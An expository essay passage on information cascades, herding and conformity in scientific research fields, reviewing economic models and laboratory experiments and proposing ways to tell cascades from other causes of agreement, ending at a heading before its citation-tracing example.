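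Banerjee assumed that signals were free and called this his model's most serious departure from reality. He expected that if signals were costly, people would rely even more on others' ideas, making herding worse. Research differs from most of the situations that economists had in mind, because collecting evidence is a researcher's job. Salaries, grants and credit for discovery all offset the cost of collecting it. They offset it least when researchers check a claim that their colleagues already accept, because the most likely result is a confirmation that few people will find interesting.

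### Who watches whom

Some researchers have far more readers than others. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, studied people who choose repeatedly and learn from those they can observe. Their best-known example is a "royal family", a small group that everyone observes but that does not observe everyone. If the family's early evidence is misleading, the whole population can settle on the wrong option. This can happen even when other people had better evidence and their early choices reflected it, because too few people were observing them.

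A few leading laboratories or the writers of a standard textbook could play this role, but their prominence alone would not be enough. The survey cites a result that people in a network converge on the right choice, even if some have far more connections than others, when observation always runs both ways and people choose whatever looks best at the moment. So in a research field, it matters a great deal whether prominent people read the work of obscure ones.

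A few people who choose without seeing anyone else's choices can help everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model the survey also describes, suppose that the tenth person has a one in ten chance of seeing no earlier choices, the hundredth a one in a hundred chance, and so on. Only seven or eight of the first thousand people would be isolated, but their choices reflect only their own signals, so new evidence keeps arriving and the rest eventually choose correctly. A newcomer from another discipline who hasn't read the literature might also bring independent evidence to a research field, though she would make mistakes that the literature could have prevented.

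Separate groups can settle on opposite answers to the same question. In *Interacting Information Cascades*, Fisher and Wooders (2015) analysed two groups that each follow the basic model and share one member. The shared member sees the earlier choices in both groups, while everyone else sees only those in their own group. In this version, an undecided person follows their own signal.

If the groups are in opposite cascades when she chooses, the evidence behind the two cascades cancels out, so she follows her own signal and ends the cascade she contradicts. If only one group is in a cascade, she joins it and carries it into the other group, whose members know that she has seen more than they have. If neither group is in a cascade, both copy her. This can do harm if she chooses early, because both groups stop learning. Fisher and Wooders show that the link leaves nobody worse off on average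 if at least four people in each group choose before her, or if signals are accurate enough.

Their real-world examples come from outside research communities, such as a study of migrants in Guatemala who took the urban custom of using contraception back to their villages. But the model is useful for thinking about disciplines that study the same question without reading each other's work. With signals that are right 60% of the time, one group's cascade is right 69% of the time under this tie-breaking rule. If a second group has independently reached the same answer, the probability that both are right rises to 84%.

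### Learning from results

Researchers also see whether ideas work. This feedback can break a wrong cascade, but it mostly concerns options that people have tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which one option pays 1 or −1 and another pays 2 or −2. Once people see the first option pay 1, they will try the second only if they think it has more than a 75% chance of paying 2. Otherwise, they stay with the first option and never discover whether the second would have paid twice as much. Similarly, a method that works reasonably well can keep a field from testing a better one.

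Kevin Zollman adapted Bala and Goyal's approach to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His scientists use whichever method currently looks better and share their results with connected colleagues. In his simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner than sparsely connected groups, but they settled on the worse method more often.

For example, suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The most optimistic researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the new method is better. Everyone sees each result as it arrives. Once the new method has had four more failures than successes, even she gives up on it. Nobody tests it after that, so no further evidence appears. If the new method is better, researchers still abandon it 20% of the time, no matter how many of them there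 are. If two equally optimistic researchers worked without seeing each other's results, both would give up only 4% of the time. A researcher who kept testing the method could later persuade the others with her results.

Such an error is not an information cascade, because everyone has used all the available evidence. Pooling that evidence would not help. Correcting the error would require new results on the method, but nobody has a reason to test it anymore.

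In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman offered research on stomach ulcers as a possible case. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be correct. He also found that either stubborn initial beliefs or limited communication could keep researchers from abandoning a promising method, but combining the two made things worse because people then took too long to agree.

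Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small studies and methods that differ only slightly. Otherwise, well-connected groups almost always reach the right answer, and they reach it sooner. In the example above, if a hundred results came in before anyone reconsidered, the risk of abandoning the better method would fall from 20% to about 1%, leaving little to gain from keeping researchers apart. All these findings come from simulations, so they are a poor basis for advising any particular field to communicate less. They do suggest that small early studies deserve less influence than they get when everyone reads them at once.

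### A checklist for a research field

These conditions are not equally important. A field whose members read and use each other's evidence is largely safe from cascades, though it can still give up on a good idea too early. When people don't read the evidence, the cost of checking matters most, because a high cost weakens the protection that strong evidence and finely graded choices would otherwise provide. A field is more exposed the more of the following are true of it:

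- People usually learn of a claim through later papers or conversation, and repeat it as simply true or false.
- Colleagues can see whether someone has adopted an idea, but not how confident she is or how much effort she has put into it.
- No single study or argument could be convincing enough to overturn the prevailing view.
- Checking an accepted claim takes a lot of work and earns little credit.
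- Newcomers have to choose a topic or framework before they have evidence of their own.
- Most people follow the same few researchers, who seldom read anyone outside their own circle.
- No separate group has worked on the same question without knowing the field's answer.
- Results arrive late, or they come only from the approach that the field already favours.

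## How people weigh other people's choices in experiments

The models described so far assume that people correctly judge how much evidence lies behind other people's choices. Economists can test this in the laboratory, where they know both the right answer and what each participant saw. Outside the laboratory, an observer can learn very little about this from choices alone. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of four people who choose A, A, A and B. Perhaps the first had a signal for A, the next two would have copied her whatever their own signals were, and the fourth had a signal for B that exactly cancelled hers. An outsider can make any run of choices look rational by assuming suitable signals.

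### Short sequences and long ones

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the first experiment to document cascades. The experimenters chose one of two urns with opposite mixtures of balls and did not tell participants which. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, which indicated the correct urn two times in three, and then publicly guessed the urn, earning money if correct. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which early guesses gave participants good reason to ignore their own ball.

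Goeree and colleagues later reanalysed 45 of these rounds, each with six guesses. A cascade began and lasted to the end in 64% of them, and at least one cascade formed and then broke in another 27%. Participants whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. If everyone had behaved as the model predicts, and followed their own ball when undecided, one cascade in five would have settled on the wrong urn.

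A cascade has little time to break in a sequence of six guesses, so Goeree and colleagues had 20 or 40 students at two Californian universities guess in turn. Students earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The researchers considered a cascade to have started once one urn led by two informative guesses. The table gives the results from the 2004 working paper.

| Signals right | People guessing in turn | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length, in guesses | Broken wrong cascades followed by a right one |
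|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 9 | 20 | 5 of 116 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 22.7% |
| 5 times in 9 | 40 | 0 of 56 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 11.0% |
| 6 times in 9 | 20 | 12 of 90 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 30.5% |
| 6 times in 9 | 40 | 8 of 60 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 20.0% |

Only 25 of the 322 sequences contained a single cascade that lasted to the end, whereas nearly all would in the basic model. When someone broke a cascade, their own signal contradicted it 84% of the time, so later participants could learn from the break. Cascades near the end of a sequence were right more often than those near the beginning.

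The paper's title sounds more reassuring than its results are. When a wrong cascade broke, a right one replaced it in just over 21% of cases, while a broken right cascade gave way to a wrong one in less than 6%. So reversals usually went in the right direction, but most wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer, and in two sequences every guess was wrong.

The fragility of cascades also depended heavily on the quality of the signals. In one additional session, with 20 people and signals that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests that people readily abandon a consensus when they know the people who started it had little information, and seldom do when they think those people were well informed.

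In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked participants about their beliefs, as well as recording their choices, to tell cascades from other herds. This is hard to do in a research field after the event.

### Too much weight on one's own signal

Participants broke cascades mostly when they held contrary signals, which carelessness would not explain. Goeree and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which people make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little money, and may also give their own signal extra weight. In the best fit, people counted their own signal as about two and a half signals. Once the model allowed for this extra weight, the fit barely improved when participants could also discount their predecessors' guesses because they thought those predecessors were careless. When the model also allowed some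 people to reason less deeply than others, the estimate fell to 1.8 signals, still well above one.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, found the same tendency in the combined data from 13 experiments. When participants would have earned more on average by following others against their own signal, they failed to do so in most cases. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although any odds better than even would have justified doing so. Weizsäcker concluded in his 2008 discussion paper that participants in these situations earned only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

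That conclusion was probably too harsh. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected to how he had calculated the best choice. He had estimated the quality of the signals from the balls participants happened to see, even though the experimenters had told participants the true quality. In a small sample, luck can make a good signal look bad. In four of the experimental set-ups, his method implied that even the first person to choose, who had nobody to copy, should sometimes have gone against her own signal.

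Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true signal quality and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions. They found that people made the best choice 60% of the time when it paid to follow others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and 92% of the time when it paid to follow their own signal. The errors lost participants fairly little money, because many occurred when the two options were almost equally good. Participants earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed themselves. The bias toward one's own signal therefore remains after the correction, but it is modest. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three economists found hardly any bias.

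A modest bias of this kind would help a research field, though the dissenters themselves would be wrong more often, just as Researcher 3 in the basic model would have helped her successors by following her own signal. If everyone counted her own signal as two and a half signals, and everyone knew this, a cascade would start only when one option led by three signals instead of two. With signals that are right 60% of the time, the cascade would be right 77% of the time, compared with 69% when people weigh their own signals correctly and follow them if undecided.

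### Counting copies as evidence

Naive inference, the error of treating each earlier choice as independent evidence, has the opposite effect. The economists Eyster and Rabin modelled people who believe that everyone else's choices reflect only their private signals. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and a naive reader sees that ten researchers have adopted an idea. Starting from even odds, she multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 ten times and reaches about 58 to 1. A reader who knows that the last eight researchers copied the first two is much less confident, and the gap between the two readers widens when contrary evidence appears.

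| What the reader knows | Correct probability that the idea is good | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adoptions | 63% | 98% |
| Ten adoptions and one contrary public result | 53% | 97% |
| The same, and an unfavourable signal of her own | 43% | 96% |

By the third row, the correct reader rejects the idea, but the naive reader adopts it, and the new evidence has barely changed her confidence. It would take ten contrary results to bring her back to even odds, plus one more for each further adopter. A field of naive readers wouldn't be fragile, because its members could accept that a failed replication was sound and still cite the original claim almost as confidently as before.

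In the basic model, naive people make the same choices as rational ones until new evidence arrives. Both start copying once one option leads by two choices, and only their confidence differs. An experiment that records only a sequence of simple guesses can therefore miss the naive people's error.

Naive inference also removes much of the protection that finely graded statements give. In an earlier example, four researchers had two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones, and reported probabilities of 60%, 69%, 60% and 50%. If they are naive, the first two reports stay the same. The third researcher counts the first report as one favourable signal and the second as two, although the second already includes the first. She subtracts one for her own unfavourable signal and reports 69%. The fourth makes the same mistake with three reports and reports 84%. A fifth researcher would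 put the probability at 97% before considering his own signal, although the first four signals cancel out.

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker designed in 2018 and that could expose the error. In one version of the game, people moved one at a time, and in the other they moved four at a time and saw only the choices of earlier groups. The arithmetic of the second version is easiest to follow if each person announces a running total, adding one for a favourable signal and subtracting one for an unfavourable signal.

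Suppose the first four people have three favourable signals (+1 each) and one unfavourable one (−1), so their announcements add up to 2. Each of the next four adds that 2 to her own signal. If their own signals are evenly divided, they announce 3, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. A naive ninth person adds all eight announcements and gets 10, but the true total is 2. The second group's announcements count the first group's evidence four times, so she has to subtract the first group's 2 three times from the second group's 8. She should therefore give the earliest announcements negative weight, which economists call anti-imitation.

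Participants rarely did this. In the four-at-a-time game, they would have done much better on average by using only their own signals. A reader of several review articles that rely on the same few studies faces a similar problem, and counting the original studies as further evidence makes the double counting worse. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) documented a more general tendency to overlook how pieces of information depend on one another.

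An experiment by Ziegelmeyer, Koessler, Bracht and Winter (2010) measured participants' confidence directly. The more matching guesses people saw, the more confident they became, even though in the basic model, guesses made within a cascade add no information. Some participants had better signals than the rest and should have broken a cascade whenever those signals contradicted it, but they did so only about a third of the time.

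Growing confidence in a cascade can be reasonable, however, because real people sometimes break cascades when they hold contrary signals. A long run in which nobody does is therefore some evidence that the crowd is right. Goeree and colleagues' data also leave it unclear whether such confidence is naive. Immediately after someone broke a cascade, 56% to 67% of people with contrary signals also went against it in three of the four set-ups, but only about a third did in the fourth, where cascades lasted longest.

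### Copying when everyone has the same evidence

Agranov and colleagues studied a situation closer to a field with open data. Students in groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn in each of 20 rounds. After every guess, each student saw a new ball that matched the urn's colour 60% of the time. In some groups, students saw all eight members' balls. In others, they also saw one another's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, so perfect reasoners would have ignored them, and people who counted them as extra evidence could have done worse.

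Averaged over the rounds, students who saw the guesses were right about 5% more often than those who saw only the balls. The advantage came mainly from rounds in which the two colours were nearly level. In those rounds, 79% of students who saw the guesses chose the colour that had come up more often, compared with 73% of the others. When one colour was well ahead, other people's guesses hardly affected students' choices. Students who scored well on a short intelligence test relied on the guesses about as much as those who scored poorly.

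The likely explanation is that people make mistakes even when they have all the evidence, and can catch some of them by seeing what others concluded. For the same reason, a researcher can benefit from the conclusions of colleagues who have read the same papers, even if she learns no new facts from them. But agreement rose more than accuracy did. The average share of a group in the majority was about 10% higher when students saw each other's guesses, so an outsider who judged the groups by how much they agreed would have overestimated the improvement in accuracy.

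One weakness of the comparison is that all 82 students who saw only the balls took part online, while about half of the 152 who also saw the guesses were in a laboratory at another university. This is unlikely to explain the result, because Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between online and laboratory sessions of the same treatment.

In other groups, students saw their own balls and everyone's guesses, but not other people's balls. They did better than students working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When everyone could see all the balls, larger groups did better than smaller ones. In the paper's simulations, perfect reasoners were right 81% of the time by the last round if they worked alone, 90% if they saw seven other people's guesses, and more than 99% if they saw everyone's balls.

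### From urns to research fields

A person can have both biases, giving her own signal too much weight and also failing to notice that other people copied. Suppose a researcher counts her own unfavourable result as two and a half signals and every adopter as one. After two adoptions she trusts her result and rejects the idea. After ten she is about 95% confident that the idea is good. Overweighting has a fixed size, while the error from naive inference grows with the number of people who copy. Most of the evidence for overweighting comes from small groups, so naive inference is the greater worry in a field with hundreds of members. No urn experiment has tested both errors together at that scale, and Goeree and colleagues assumed that people read others' choices without bias when they estimated the weight at two and a half signals.

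A much larger online experiment shows that early choices can change what becomes popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in these worlds, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The songs people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but for most songs the outcome was hard to predict.

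A research field's popular topics might vary in much the same way if we could rerun its history. The experiment is weaker evidence about which claims a field accepts as true. Visitors may have listened to popular songs first to save time, or enjoyed sharing other people's taste, and neither involves inferring what evidence other people have. There was also no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether a group would settle on a wrong one.

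Urn experiments with students can show how people use simple evidence of known quality when they have no career at stake and no colleagues to please. If people miscount evidence under those conditions, training alone seems unlikely to protect researchers. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which Alevy, Haigh and List found that financial professionals also followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

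We can't infer from these experiments how large either error is in a research field. A scientist doesn't know that her pilot study is right exactly 60% of the time, and she may have good reasons to think it better or worse than her colleagues' evidence. She can also ask them what they found, which participants could not do. But Goeree and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after every sequence and could work out how far to trust the crowd, while a researcher may wait decades for the answer. Participants also saw every guess in order and knew what each person had been able to see. Readers of a literature usually lack that record, so they can mistake a copied claim for independent evidence even if they would never knowingly count it as such.

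## Telling a cascade from other causes of agreement

Researchers in a field may agree because they copied one another, but agreement alone doesn't show that they did. Research on financial markets long overlooked this. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2015) says that empirical studies looked for traders who made the same decisions and called any such cluster a herd, without connecting it to the mechanisms in theories of herding. But traders who had all read the same bad news would also sell together, even if none of them copied the others.

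Scientists can agree for several reasons. To tell these apart, we need to know what people privately believe, what they would have believed without their colleagues' influence, and what would change their minds.

### Agreement because the evidence is good

The simplest explanation for agreement is that everyone saw the same convincing result. Suppose an experiment's published result is 20 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Readers who start at even odds become 95% confident in the claim. A researcher who also has a private signal against the claim, of a kind that is right 60% of the time, is still 93% confident and accepts the claim.

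Suppose an experiment persuades a researcher to accept a claim regardless of her private signal. Choices in a cascade don't depend on private signals either, so we can't tell from her choice alone whether she is in one. But she relies on the experiment rather than on her colleagues. She would have accepted the claim even if she had been the first to decide, and she can explain which result persuaded her.

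### Private doubts behind public agreement

People may also agree in public because dissent could damage their reputation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about how the labour market judges them can rationally ignore substantial private information and copy other managers' investments. In their model, nobody knows which managers are able. Able managers tend to receive the same signal because their signals are informative, while the others' signals are noise, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague looks less able.

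A research example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose half of researchers are able. Their signals are right 80% of the time, and any two able researchers receive the same signal. Everyone else's signal is a coin toss. Two researchers decide in turn whether to back an idea, and observers later learn whether it was good. If observers assume that both followed their own signals, they estimate the second researcher's chance of being able as follows.

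| Second researcher's choice | She was right | She was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first researcher's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first researcher's | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong harms a researcher's reputation much less when others are wrong too. Suppose the first researcher backs an idea and the second has an unfavourable signal. The two signals cancel, so the idea is equally likely to be good or bad. Observers will on average put the chance that the second researcher is able at 33% if she follows her own signal and 56% if she copies the first. Even if she had further evidence that observers didn't know about, she would copy unless she was about 88% sure that the first researcher was wrong.

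Observers who understand her incentives will learn nothing from her agreement, but she still has no reason to dissent if they would take dissent as evidence that her signal was contrary. The pressure to agree depends on the assumption that able people make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, observers' estimate that she is able would fall to 29% after a wrong choice, whether or not others had made the same choice, and she would gain nothing by copying.

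Some people simply like to do what their colleagues do, even when their careers don't depend on it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this preference to the kind of model Zollman used, in which scientists test one of two methods and share their results. A scientist values method A at

k(a − b) + her estimate of A's success rate

where a and b are the numbers of colleagues who used A and B in the last round, and k is the strength of her wish to conform. She values B in the same way, with a and b swapped. Suppose all nine of her colleagues use A. If k is 0.01, she will switch to B only if she thinks its success rate is more than 18 percentage points higher. If k is 0.1, the gap would have to be more than 180 points, so no evidence could persuade her to switch.

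Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten scientists choosing between two methods, one that worked 50% of the time and one that worked 55% of the time. Without pressure to conform, 96% of the groups came to believe in the better method and use it. When k, the strength of that pressure, was 0.1, only 55% of groups ended up using it. When k was 1, everyone in the group used the same method in 99% of the simulations, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%.

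Weatherall and O'Connor's historical examples include Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician. He knew that variolation, a deliberate mild infection with smallpox, protected people against the disease, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians. If he was conforming, he differed from someone in a cascade, who believes that the crowd is probably right. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that conformity and cascades can produce very similar behaviour, and that historical cases often have other explanations. The doctors who rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's advice to wash their hands may have been conforming, but they may also have found his theory implausible or thought him a quack.

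An experiment by Baron and colleagues suggests one way to distinguish copying others for information from conforming to fit in. When people were told that a task was important and could earn money for correct answers, they conformed less on easy tasks but more on hard ones. Someone who only wants to fit in should conform less when correct answers earn money. Someone who is unsure of the answer and thinks that others know it has more reason to copy them.

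### Crowding into a topic

Researchers can crowd into a topic without agreeing that its central claim is true, and they may do so even when they all have the same information. In *Maximizing the value of science*, Mandler (2011) assumes that scientists share everything they know and choose the project with the highest expected value. They still herd, and Mandler explicitly distinguishes this from the herding described by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

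Suppose each project in an established field is worth 1. The first project in a new field is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. If it succeeds, later projects there are also worth 3, and if it fails, later scientists return to the established field. Ten scientists choose in turn. If they all stay in the established field, their work is worth 10 in total. If the first scientist tries the new field, her project is worth 0 on average, but the other nine are worth an average of 2 each, for a total of 18. She still chooses the established field because her own project is worth more there, and the others do the same for the same reason.

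Mandler's historical example is from particle physics, where many physicists had abandoned quantum field theory by the late 1960s for a fashionable alternative called the bootstrap model. A relatively isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on the kind of field theory that later became part of the standard model. Isolation may have helped them, but one success is little evidence of how often isolated groups waste their time.

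The kind of news a field produces also affects crowding. In *Research Waves*, Baccara, Levy and Razin (2024) modeled researchers who must commit to one of two fields and whose careers depend on how promising others think their field is. In one version, the only possible news is bad, such as the discovery that a type of drug has serious side effects. While no bad news arrives, confidence grows fastest in the field with the most researchers, because problems there would have been the easiest to find. Everyone therefore joins the field that looked slightly better at the start, unless bad news arrives early enough. Grants can move the whole crowd to the other field but never divide it between the two. If the only possible news is a breakthrough, confidence in the crowded field falls while none arrives, and a second group may eventually try the other field.

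Career rewards can also keep people on a topic after they learn it is probably unimportant. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, modelled researchers who earn citations while they work on a topic, whether or not it proves valuable. These researchers continue after discouraging public news if career rewards are strong enough, but always abandon the topic without those rewards. Since everyone has seen the news, nobody is inferring hidden evidence from colleagues' choices.

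The three economists tested this idea on 857,025 papers about human genes. Papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on more-studied ones, compared with an average of 2.85 for all papers. The comparison adjusted for how many diseases large genetic surveys had linked to each gene. Senior researchers and scientists employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health, whose careers should depend less on citations, tended to work on less-studied genes. This fits the career explanation, but senior researchers may also have more evidence of their own, and so less reason to copy.

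Removing career rewards would not be a clean test either. In the model of Lowery and colleagues, citations also reward researchers for work whose value may not become clear for years. Without this reward, fewer people do research, and in some cases nobody does.

A related explanation is that researchers avoid risk. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) found that this caution can produce herding that is surprisingly hard to eliminate. Rewards for risky research, like those the US National Science Foundation had announced, had a small but significant effect on scientific progress in his models.

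Gross and Bergstrom (2024) explain why such caution can be rational. Other scientists see a researcher's results, but not how hard she worked or how risky her project was, so a failed bold project can look like laziness. If the community rewards only results, people work hard but avoid risk. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher needs one publishable result to get her next job. A standard project has a 90% chance of producing one, while a bold project has a 20% chance of producing one worth ten times as much. The bold project is worth more than twice as much on average, but she sensibly chooses the standard one.

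Funders can reinforce this caution. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of peer review, points out that agencies typically average reviewers' scores, which puts novel proposals at a disadvantage because they seldom get consistently high ratings. Caution can lead researchers to the same topics because established topics tend to have the tested methods and sympathetic reviewers that make a project safe.

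### Sincere agreement on a weak theory

A field can also settle on a weak theory because of whom it promotes. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field in which some scientists hold a better theory and others a worse one. They never change sides, and their students inherit their views. A randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether each candidate gets tenure, and slightly favours those from their own side.

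Let α be the chance that an unbiased evaluator refuses a candidate who holds the better theory, and β the chance that they promote one who holds the worse theory. The field's power is 1 − β, the chance that an unbiased evaluator refuses a candidate who holds the worse theory. The strength of the bias is ε. If power is less than α + ε/(1 + ε), the worse theory wins whenever the better theory's initial share of tenured scientists is below

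½ × [1 − (1 − α − β)/(ε(α + β))]

Suppose unbiased evaluators would refuse 40% of candidates who hold the better theory (α = 0.4) and promote 50% of those who hold the worse one (β = 0.5). If ε is 0.2, evaluators who hold the worse theory are a fifth more likely than unbiased ones to do either, and evaluators who hold the better theory are a fifth less likely. The better theory then declines if fewer than 22% of tenured scientists hold it. At 10%, for example, its candidates get tenure 54% of the time and their rivals 58%, whereas without bias the rates would be 60% and 50%. The better theory gradually disappears, although its supporters do better work on average and both sides are equally biased.

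More persuasion would not help, because nobody in the model changes their mind. But if a better test raised the field's power from 50% to 54%, the better theory's share would start to grow. Akerlof and Michaillat compare this with the slow acceptance of Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, which won few converts until better observations, especially through Galileo's telescopes, made the old theory hard to defend.

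Good tests don't correct a field's mistakes if promotion doesn't depend on them. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published statistics suggesting that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than less drastic surgery. Surgeons still used it in 86% of breast cancer operations in 1968. A large randomised trial confirmed Crile's findings in 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that the operation persisted because young surgeons advanced by showing that they could perform it. Their cases illustrate the model but don't rule out other explanations, since established surgeons also had reputations to protect.

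Scientists can also mislead themselves by copying whatever seems to work. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which scientists collected data, built theories in the form of small neural networks, and copied parts of one another's theories. The study defined a theory's perceived success as how well it fitted the data already collected, and its actual success as how well it predicted the part of the simulated world it was meant to explain.

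In Louis and Dubova's simulated research communities, theories looked better than they were even when scientists didn't copy each other. This is unsurprising, because a theory fitted to limited data usually fits those data best. The gap between perceived and actual success was wider when scientists strongly preferred to copy theories that appeared successful. Such copying improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse, and the average hardly changed. Scientists who studied the same phenomena also made more similar predictions. Communities tuned to maximise perceived success outranked 81% of randomly configured ones on perceived success but only 32% on actual success.

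The simulated scientists lacked data that nobody had collected, partly because they tended to experiment where their theories already worked. Hidden private signals were not the main problem, because the scientists shared data and could compare theories directly. The simulations also gave everyone in a community the same copying strategy, and a real field with more varied habits might do better.

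### What each account predicts

The table compares these explanations with two kinds of cascade, one in which people correctly judge how much evidence lies behind others' choices and one in which they make naive inferences. Its entries are deductions from the models, and agreement in a real field may have several of these causes at once.

| Cause of agreement | Anonymous opinions | Response to a small contrary result | Effect of removing career rewards | Reasons people give |
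|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, careful reasoning | Match public ones, but independent impressions are divided | Confidence drops and people use their own evidence again | Little | Earlier adopters probably had good evidence |
| Cascade, naive inference | Match public ones, but independent impressions are divided | Hardly any | Little | So many people have reached the same conclusion |
| Good shared evidence | Match public ones, and so do independent impressions | Confidence drops slightly | None | Specific results that they can explain |
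| Reputation | More doubtful than public ones | Little public change | People voice their doubts | Merits in public, fear of being wrong alone in private |
| Career rewards | Many think the topic gets too much attention | Work continues while it earns credit | People change topics or do less research | The topic is productive and well cited |
| Aversion to research risk | Many think riskier topics are more valuable | Little, if the topic still yields safe papers | More people take risks | They need a dependable result |
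| Conformity | More doubtful than public ones | Private beliefs change more than behaviour | Little | Merits in public, colleagues' disapproval in private |
| Biased evaluation | Match public ones, and so do independent impressions | Established researchers don't switch | The minority grows slowly if bias no longer affects promotion | Rival work doesn't meet the field's standards |
| Copying apparent success | Match public ones | Little, unless it tests the theory in new conditions | Little | The theory fits the available data best |

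Mandler's version of crowding is an exception in the fifth row. In his version, scientists choose the most valuable project they can find, so they would stay on the topic even if nobody counted citations.

### An invented field

Suppose 100 researchers study a wheat disease. In print, 90 of them blame a soil fungus, and most of them work on it. This agreement is consistent with every row of the table.

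An anonymous survey finds that 86 of the researchers privately think the fungus is responsible. That counts against reputation and conformity as explanations for the agreement, because both predict many more private doubts. Career rewards and caution might explain why so many people work on the fungus, but not why they sincerely believe it is responsible.

Respondents also say what they would think if they gave no weight to their colleagues' opinions. Only 55 still blame the fungus. The number should have been close to 86 if good shared evidence had persuaded them, and it should also have been high if they had chosen the theory for its fit to the data or if years of training had made it convincing. A cascade is now the best explanation. People find it hard to set aside what their colleagues think, so the real number may be lower than 55.

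Next, a small trial finds the disease in soil without the fungus. Average confidence in the fungus theory falls from 96% to 95%. In the basic model, with signals that are right 60% of the time, careful reasoners in a cascade would have started at only 63% and fallen to 53%. Strong shared evidence could explain the small change, but the answers about independent impressions have already made that unlikely. Naive inference could also explain it, since naive copiers can become fully confident even when they are wrong, according to *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010). A cascade is still the best explanation.

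Finally, 80 of the researchers apply for secure ten-year posts, and a foundation chooses 40 by lottery. Three years later, 33 of the winners and 35 of the losers still work on the fungus. Career rewards don't seem to be the main reason researchers stay, but the groups are so small that an effect of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Some winners may also have stayed because they already had the equipment.

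If only 50 people had blamed the fungus anonymously, the survey could not have distinguished concern for reputation from conformity. The field could then test for each by hiding researchers' views from promotion committees but not from their colleagues. People worried about their careers should speak up under those conditions, while conformists should stay quiet.

If independent impressions had matched public opinion, the main alternatives to a cascade would have been good evidence, biased evaluation and copying apparent success. If plant scientists from outside the field assessed the same evidence and were also convinced, biased evaluation would be less likely. Promotion records could show whether equally good candidates who doubted the fungus theory did worse when its supporters evaluated them. A trial in a climate where nobody had studied the disease could test whether the theory fitted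 only the existing data.

All these tests concern what keeps people in agreement now, which may differ from what first led them to agree. Researchers who joined in a cascade might sit on hiring committees twenty years later and favour candidates who share their view. By then, even independent impressions might support the fungus theory, because most people who doubted it would never have got jobs. To find out how the agreement began, someone would have to establish when each researcher adopted the theory and what evidence they had then.

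## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

The published record preserves some of the history that a survey of current opinion misses. Each paper has a date and a list of the earlier work its authors chose to cite. A reader can use these to trace a claim back to the experiments behind it and count them.

### The procedure

1. State one claim precisely. "Protein X matters in this disease" is too vague, because two papers could support it without having anything to do with each other. "Patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of protein X, and fibres from people with other muscle diseases don't" is specific enough for a biopsy to contradict.
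2. Collect every paper that asserts or disputes the claim. This requires a search by subject, because following references backwards never leads to a paper that nobody cites.
3. Mark the papers that contain data on whether the claim is true. Reviews usually don't, and neither do experiments that take the claim for granted.
4. Follow the citations. For each paper, record what the authors wrote about the claim, what they cited for it, and whether the cited work supports what they wrote.
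5. Count the independent sources. Two papers about the same patients are one source. Two papers from one laboratory are worth less than two from separate ones, because a flaw in the laboratory's methods could affect both.

### A protein in muscle

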